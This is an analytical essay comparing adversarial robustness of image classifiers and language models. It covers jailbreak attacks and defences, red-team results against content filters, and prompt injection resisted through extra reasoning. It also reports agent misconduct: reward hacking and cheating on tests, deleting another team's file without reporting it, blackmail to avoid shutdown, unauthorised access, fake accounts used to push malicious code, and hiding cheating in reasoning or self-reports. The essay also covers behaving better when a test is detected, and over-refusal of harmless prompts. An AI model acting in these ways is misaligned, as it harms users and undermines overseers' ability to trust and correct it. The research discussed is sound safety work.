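Letting image classifiers refuse inputs helps less than one might expect. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) studies classifiers that must label the original image correctly and either reject or correctly label every altered version within ε. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a classifier could build one that has no option to reject and withstands changes of up to ε/2.

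Suppose an attacker alters a picture by at most ε/2 and the first classifier rejects the result. The new classifier then searches all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one for one that the first classifier accepts. There must be one, because the original is in range. Any picture it finds is within ε of the original, where the first classifier never gives a wrong label, so the new classifier can copy that label. The search would take far too much computation to run, but it needs no extra training data.

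The reverse also holds, so letting a classifier reject pictures roughly doubles the perturbation bound it can withstand. In 2021, the best classifier trained without extra pictures had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255, while the record at 8/255 was about 66%, even with extra pictures. With Tramèr's construction, rejection could have raised robust accuracy at 8/255 to about 79%, but the classifier would also have failed on about a fifth of unaltered pictures. Tramèr checked 14 published defences that reject suspicious pictures. The reported results for 12 of them implied an ordinary classifier far better than any known, and other researchers have completely broken many of these defences.

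The proof does not apply to a request for bomb-making instructions. It requires the classifier to accept the original picture, so that the search has something to find, but a language model should refuse even the original request. The model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and its developer can make that easier by having it refuse when in doubt.

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how much a cautious filter reduces the quality of a system's writing. Their system continued stories by one sentence, and the filter had to block any sentence that introduced a physical injury. They set it to block every sentence it scored above about 0.2% for injury, so it rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Readers still preferred the filtered continuation in 49.4% of comparisons with unfiltered ones, where 50% would mean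 no loss of quality. The loss was small because the system could write another sentence whenever the filter rejected one.

A user who asks a chemistry question needs an answer to that question, not a different one. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tested an existing method that disturbs a model's internal activations to provoke harmful replies and trains the model to refuse anyway. After this training, six standard attacks on Llama 2, a small open model, succeeded at most 1% of the time, but the model's score on harmless prompts fell from 78% to 13%.

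Refusal also has to work across a series of requests. Rando and colleagues point out that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. A model could judge each question correctly in isolation and still supply the complete answer. Refusal therefore makes the task easier than classifying perturbed images, but only for harms that a model can recognise from the information it has.

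### Words instead of pixels

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini estimated that a picture has about a million continuous values and a prompt has perhaps a thousand words, each drawn from about 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). That still allows 10^5000 prompts, more than the 10^3780 permitted versions of a CIFAR-10 picture. Text's advantage therefore doesn't come from having fewer possible inputs.

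Language models may be easier to patch because attackers can't make tiny changes to text, whereas attacks on images combine thousands of changes that are each too small to matter alone. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, removed this obstacle in an experiment on OpenAI's o1 models. They let the attacker replace words with arbitrary lists of numbers, fed straight into the network and tuned by gradient descent. With enough of these lists and no limit on their size, the attack succeeded almost every time. Ordinary users can't do this because they can only type words.

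Developers can directly change the numbers that represent each token inside a language model, and some do this during training. In this method, called continuous adversarial training, they apply the min–max objective to those numbers. They can then search with gradients, as they do for images, which takes little compute. The search covers a larger set of inputs than any user could type.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that a model trained this way may resist an elaborate optimised attack but comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. They explain that training protects against inputs close to the training prompts, but an ordinary rewording may not be close to any of them. Their remedy uses a second language model to generate prompts likely to produce a given harmful reply. They generated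 1,000 prompts for each kind of harm, kept the 16 most effective from each set, and applied continuous adversarial training to the resulting 1,600.

Hu and colleagues report much higher robustness than earlier methods achieved. They also prove that if no loss exceeds M, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by an average of τ (measured as total variation, the largest gap in probability that the two sources give to any set of prompts), then

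$$\left|R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{generated}}\right| \le 2M\tau$$

where R is the average loss under attack. A better generator therefore gives a better estimate of the real risk, though nobody can measure τ for all the ways people might phrase a request. Better image generators also produced much of the recent progress on CIFAR-10, so text may be following the same path a few years later.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) supports Carlini's concern that success is harder to verify on text. It compares seven language models and finds that their ranking depends on how attack success is measured. One defence, which paraphrases each prompt before it reaches the model, cut attack success from 45% to 5% on one model. On another, attacks succeeded 60% of the time with the defence and 50% without it, according to a provisional, rule-based judge.

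### Learning from a few examples

A model that can already recognize many kinds of harm may not need a training example of each. Le and colleagues tested this with a training set of only 66 short statements about character, mostly of the kind found in personality questionnaires. They trained the model to agree with 45 statements of good traits, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 that expressed flattery, malice or a tendency to make things up. As in the method that ruined Llama 2, they disturbed the model's internal activations during training to provoke the wrong answer. The earlier method uses about 150,000 harmless examples and 4,500 harmful ones, while theirs uses no harmful requests and takes five to ten minutes.

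The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after this training.

| Attack | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| GCG | 27% | 0% | 40% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 12% | 0% | 7% | 6% |
| AutoPrompt | 18% | 0% | 17% | 12% |
| PAIR | 25% | 3% | 15% | 11% |
| TAP | 26% | 6% | 21% | 20% |

On other collections of harmful requests, Llama 3's average error rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. The content of the statements mattered, because when Le and colleagues trained Llama 3 to give the opposite answers, TAP succeeded 38% of the time, more often than before any training. Training on traits, like training on ethical reasoning, is an attempt to teach a general rule instead of a list of repairs, and a very small amount of it had a large effect on Llama 3.

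The results on Llama 2 are much weaker, so the method may depend on what a model has already learned. The trained Llama 3 also refused 97.3% of a set of harmless prompts written to look alarming, which suggests that it had learned to avoid anything that sounds dangerous. Le and colleagues present this figure as an improvement on the earlier method's 99.6%. The trained model's score on ordinary conversation fell from 0.794 to 0.734.

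The attacks in the table are standard ones, which nobody had adapted to this defence. Published defences for language models have often failed against attacks adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 such defences, most with a success rate above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

### Direct tests of the loop

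Ziegler and colleagues trained their injury filter on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts, then patched it three times by retraining it on a new set of attacks. Contractors wrote the first set by hand, and a language model paraphrased those attacks to make the second. For the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter and suggested replacements.

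Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure before the three rounds and 26 minutes afterwards. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44 (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). On ordinary stories, the filter missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after, so a conventional test would have shown neither improvement nor harm. Robust image classifiers, by contrast, usually lose accuracy on unaltered images.

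The remaining failures tended to be milder, with injuries implied rather than stated. However, when the researchers attacked the filter themselves, using different strategies from the contractors, they still found explicit injuries that it missed. Doubling the effort attackers needed is a modest gain for such a narrow task, but the filter also went through only three rounds of attacks, whereas Mądry and colleagues' network had about 78,000 updates, each with fresh attacks.

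In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) automated the loop and ran many more rounds. They turned language models with between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. The main attack added ten tokens, chosen using gradients, to the end of a message. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked messages to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean messages. On several tasks, attack success fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

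They then asked how much computation each side needs. For a given model, the attacker's cost of keeping a 2% success rate grew more slowly than the defender's spending on training, roughly as

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much computation would only double the computation the attacker needed. The attacker had this advantage at every model size in the study. But larger models took more computation to attack relative to the computation needed to defend them, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually win if the trend continues. Larger models also needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, which supports the idea that they generalise better. They still used more computation in total.

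Without training on attacks, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others, and size also did not predict robustness in the 2026 comparison of seven models. The protection from training did not carry over to every new attack. When the attacker's tokens came nine tenths of the way through the message instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their resistance and smaller ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, models of every size failed to resist reliably.

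This is probably the closest published equivalent of the image benchmark for text, because the researchers could check failures automatically, limit the attack and reuse the original labels. Against the attack used in training, patching worked better than on CIFAR-10, where an attacker can still turn about a fifth of correct answers into errors. But the comparison favors text, because the attacker controlled only ten tokens and gradients are a poorer guide to choosing words than to changing pixels. A better search might find many more failures. Outside the trained set, the results for text and images look much more alike.

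Later methods have reduced the computation needed to train models on attacks, but they have not settled whether language models are easier to patch. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give extra weight to the hardest attacked examples but still describe language models as vulnerable to new attack strategies.

### More reasoning before the reply

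An image classifier usually does the same amount of computation for every picture. Many language models can do more on difficult cases by writing out their reasoning before they reply. Zaremba and colleagues varied how much reasoning o1-preview and o1-mini did, without training them on any of the attacks. In one set of tests, the models had to solve mathematical problems and ignore a marked passage that the attacker had written. The attacker tried, for instance, to make the model answer 42 or give the correct answer plus one. For any fixed amount of attacking effort, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more. The same happened in most tests where a model read web pages that contained planted instructions.

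Reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information. An AI attacker that could reword its request up to 25 times usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to unclear rules than to a lack of robustness. Once the attacker removes any sign of bad intent, the model's policy may allow an answer that still serves the original purpose. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule correctly only if its developer has worked out what the rule is.

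People who tried to make o1-preview break its content rules needed an average of 11.0 attempts at its lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at its highest. The chance of success per attempt therefore fell from roughly 9% to 4%, about the same proportional improvement as Ziegler and colleagues got from three rounds of patching. Extra reasoning also tends to improve a model's ordinary work, so developers don't have to give up accuracy to gain this robustness.

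Two later papers narrow the claim. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only when the reasoning was hidden from attackers. When attackers could access the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, and against attacks that resemble their training data. If so, reasoning can supplement patching but cannot replace it.

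### Filters, monitoring and repairs

The image benchmark tests one fixed model, and the attacker has a complete copy of it. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can add filters, monitor how people use the model, and change it after an attack. The attacker has to get past all of these defenses at once.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, from 2025, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the share of harmless requests refused. In the version from January 2026, a cheap detector reads the model's internal activations during every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger filter. This version adds about 1% to the cost and refused 0.05%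 of harmless requests in a month of real use. That is far below the refusal rates of the retrained Llama models, though ordinary traffic contains few requests as difficult as those in the test of those models.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, paid people to attack successive versions of their defenses. They counted a failure as high-risk if a single approach got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

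| Version | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final version, with activation detectors | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The three later versions had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the earliest version's rate. That is good evidence of progress, although the questions and payments also changed. It is less certain that the last version improved on the one before it. Testers found one failure in 198,000 attempts, and the previous version's rate would have produced one or two.

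No paid tester found an approach that made the final version answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that outside experts, with a lot of effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the previous version, meaning single approaches that work on most questions in a subject. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested remained open to some kind of bypass. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) adds that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

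Even an imperfect filter can make an attack slow and easy to notice. If an attacker needs tens of thousands of attempts against a company's model, they have to send them to the company, which can block the account and train its filters on what it finds. This differs from attacking an image classifier on one's own computer, where an attacker can make any number of attempts unseen. But a repair can come too late if the first successful attack is enough to cause serious harm.

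A second safeguard adds less when it fails on the same inputs as the first. If 10% of attacks work on a model and 5% get past its filter, 0.5% do both when the failures are unrelated, but 5% do both when every attack that gets past the filter also works on the model. An adaptive attacker looks for inputs that defeat both. Anthropic reports that its activation detectors and filters catch somewhat different things. Rando and colleagues warn that such complicated, partly secret systems are also harder for outsiders to test, so weaknesses may stay hidden until someone exploits them.

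These filters still need patching. Anthropic redesigned them after testers found ways past the first version. But they only need to recognise a few kinds of serious harm, and the model can still answer everything else. This gives language models a clearer advantage over the image benchmark than any property of text does. The advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because anyone can then run the model without the filters, test attacks in private, and keep using the old version after a repair.

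## Misbehaviour without an attacker

A jailbreak, like an attack on an image, needs somebody who wants the model to fail. An AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by running commands or editing files) can also misbehave during routine work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. Nobody had searched for a request that would make it misbehave, but it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

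Most people who give an agent work are not searching for the request that would do the most damage, so a poor worst-case result on images may have little to do with how often agents fail them.

### Chance and the determined attacker

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said that attackers were not his only worry, and that thinking about them is a good way to estimate the true worst case. If an attacker cannot make a model deceive its user, the model will not do so by accident either, because the attacker would have found any failure that chance could produce.

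Write U for the inputs that come up in ordinary use, A for the inputs an attacker may try, and F for the inputs on which the model fails. Carlini's argument is then

$$U\subseteq A \ \text{ and }\ A\cap F=\varnothing \quad\Longrightarrow\quad U\cap F=\varnothing$$

The logic is sound, but both conditions are hard to meet. On the image benchmark, A contains only altered copies of the test pictures, so a classifier that withstood every attack could still misclassify a new photograph. People attacking a language model can type anything, including ordinary requests, but they usually look for particular failures. Testers who try to extract weapons instructions don't find out whether the model deletes other people's files. And when testers find nothing, F may still contain inputs they missed.

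The argument also works in only one direction. If an attacker does find a failure, that shows F is not empty, but not how often users will run into it. Ordinary image classifiers, after all, fail completely under attack and still label nearly all unaltered pictures correctly. For ordinary use, what matters is the probability that a typical input x causes a failure,

$$p=\Pr_{x\sim U}\left[x\in F\right]$$

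and patching can make p very small while leaving an attacker plenty to find.

Besides chance and attackers, an agent's own search can expose flaws. When a program checks an agent's work, the agent may find a way to pass the check without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Reinforcement learning can make this more likely because it strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including the use of loopholes. The agent then finds flaws in the check far more often than it would by acting at random, even though nobody has chosen a damaging input. This is a small-scale version of Davis's worry about an enormous search for actions that score well.

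### How often agents cheat

The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

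| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the test cannot reliably rank the best models, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. Even GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest rate, would be expected to cheat on about eight of every thousand tasks a company gave it, if it cheated as often in use as in the test.

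Gray Swan also measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The rates are 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, both lower than the rate at which it cheats with no attacker present, and 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both higher than its cheating rate. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, and a real attacker can try more than once, but resistance to attackers and good conduct on ordinary work seem partly separate. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in what they read, although they cheat more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

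AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. Every model sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted, for example by looking up the answer online or attacking a system outside the task. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that training methods, including alignment training, have a large influence. That conclusion is encouraging for patching, as is the drop from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, though Gray Swan's figures don't show which training changes produced it.

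Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking challenges and checked every run for cheating. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved it, and only one model never cheated. Earlier audits of similar challenges had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Some of that difference may come from the models and the setup, but a failure can also seem much rarer than it is when nobody looks for it carefully.

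Users report that agents also misbehave outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 of these reports from public posts. An AI classifier rated 79% as negligible or minor and 121, or 3.4%, as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't show how often agents misbehave without a count of all the tasks agents performed. People are also more likely to post about a deleted database than about an edit that went slightly beyond what they asked for.

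Severe failures seem to be much rarer than cheating, which makes them hard to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's first search found only three of them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found all four cases and no others of similar or worse severity. All four happened in hacking tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the real internet, so they are weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary work.

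### Repairs that fit the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix one kind of failure that needs no attacker. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models had sometimes taken seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this left a gap, so a model acting as an agent fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines.

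They first tried direct patching, generating dilemmas similar to the test and training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant turned down the unethical option. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

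However, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because the developer loses a working test while the underlying problem remains. One-step adversarial training had much the same fault, since the collapsed networks still resisted the attack used in training but failed under PGD.

A less direct fix generalised better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. These were quite unlike the test because the model never had to act. Training on three million tokens of them reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas had, and gave the best overall result on the audits. Most of the effect depended on the quality of the replies. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to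 fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Teaching reasons and character therefore seems to work better than listing forbidden acts. Similarly, a general smoothness penalty protected image classifiers against unfamiliar attacks better than training on known ones did.

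*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for another Anthropic team seven months later, is less hopeful. Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues selected the methods that generalized best and tested them on older models against one family of failures, while Lindsey describes what usually happens. Lindsey's account is probably the better guide to a typical repair.

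The evidence that repairs carry over is stronger for failures that researchers can measure well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced the failures they targeted. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents did better than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that the approach would work on a failure that nobody has described.

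Instructions can have narrow effects too. Kouremetis told the models not to cheat, then added a list of prohibited acts and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more than they had without the warning. Some of the remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the system that ran the test.

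### When a model recognises a test

An image classifier gives the same picture the same label whether or not anyone is measuring its accuracy, but a language model may behave better when it detects signs of a test, such as an implausible company or a suspiciously accessible file. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Retraining can therefore improve a model's score either by changing how it behaves or by making it better at detecting tests.

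Suppose that a model recognises a share q of its tests, and misbehaves at a rate $p_r$ in those and $p_u$ in the rest. Its measured rate is

$$p_{\text{measured}} = q\,p_r + (1-q)\,p_u$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of the tests it does. If it recognises 20% of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 8%. If further training raises that share to 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the model still misbehaves 10% of the time.

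OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained two OpenAI models to reason about written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

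The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement. It is less likely to explain all of it. By the formula above, if $p_u$ had stayed the same, o3 would have had to recognise at least 97% of the tests after training for its rate to fall from 13% to 0.4%. Some of the repair was probably real, but we can't tell how much from the published rates.

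Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a 2026 AISI hacking test with internet access. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or the models recognising the test explains this.

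Models don't always behave better when they believe they are being tested. In the four cases of unauthorised access, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. A model that believes this may attack whatever it finds because it assumes none of it is real. So developers can't ensure good behaviour by making every situation look like a test.

Asking a model whether it cheated is also unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and said it was wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left the cheating out, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Lindsey expects written reasoning to become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without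 written reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that read a model's internal activations.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice questioned whether Anthropic's tests are sensitive enough. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's next report raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

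In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, it attributes little of the models' safety so far to patching, and the protection from limited abilities will shrink as models improve.

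### Easier, harder or not comparable

Common failures are easier to patch when there is no attacker. The developer only has to make them rare on the work people actually give the model. They are also easy to find, since a hundred runs of an agent that cheats 4% of the time will contain about four examples. Monitoring can catch many of the failures that remain. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, and in 5 cases the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all of them.

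Rare and serious failures are harder to patch, because the developer has few examples to train on and cannot easily tell whether a repair worked. If n independent runs contain no failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that severe misbehaviour happens less than once in a million tasks would take about three million clean runs. Those runs would also have to resemble real use closely enough that the model didn't treat them as tests. No known method finds failures in an agent's conduct as reliably as gradients find image perturbations that cause errors.

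Agents can also pick up misbehaviour from one another, whereas a classifier that mislabels one picture is no more likely to mislabel the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. When no teammate had submitted anything yet, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when they saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Developers of agent teams may therefore have to catch a failure before other agents see it, as well as train against it later.

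The share of images on which an attacker can still fool the best classifiers gives no reason to expect agents to cheat on a fifth of tasks, or on 1%, in ordinary use. The closest image equivalent of ordinary agent behaviour is accuracy on unaltered images, which is nearly perfect on CIFAR-10 even without training on attacks. That comparison would make agents look too reliable, because a classifier chooses from ten labels and has no loophole to exploit, while an agent can choose from countless actions and may have learned that some shortcuts are rewarded.

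The weak transfer between kinds of image change is more relevant, because Kutasov and colleagues' direct patching also transferred weakly. In both settings, a developer who tests a repair only on the failures that prompted it will overestimate how much it fixed.
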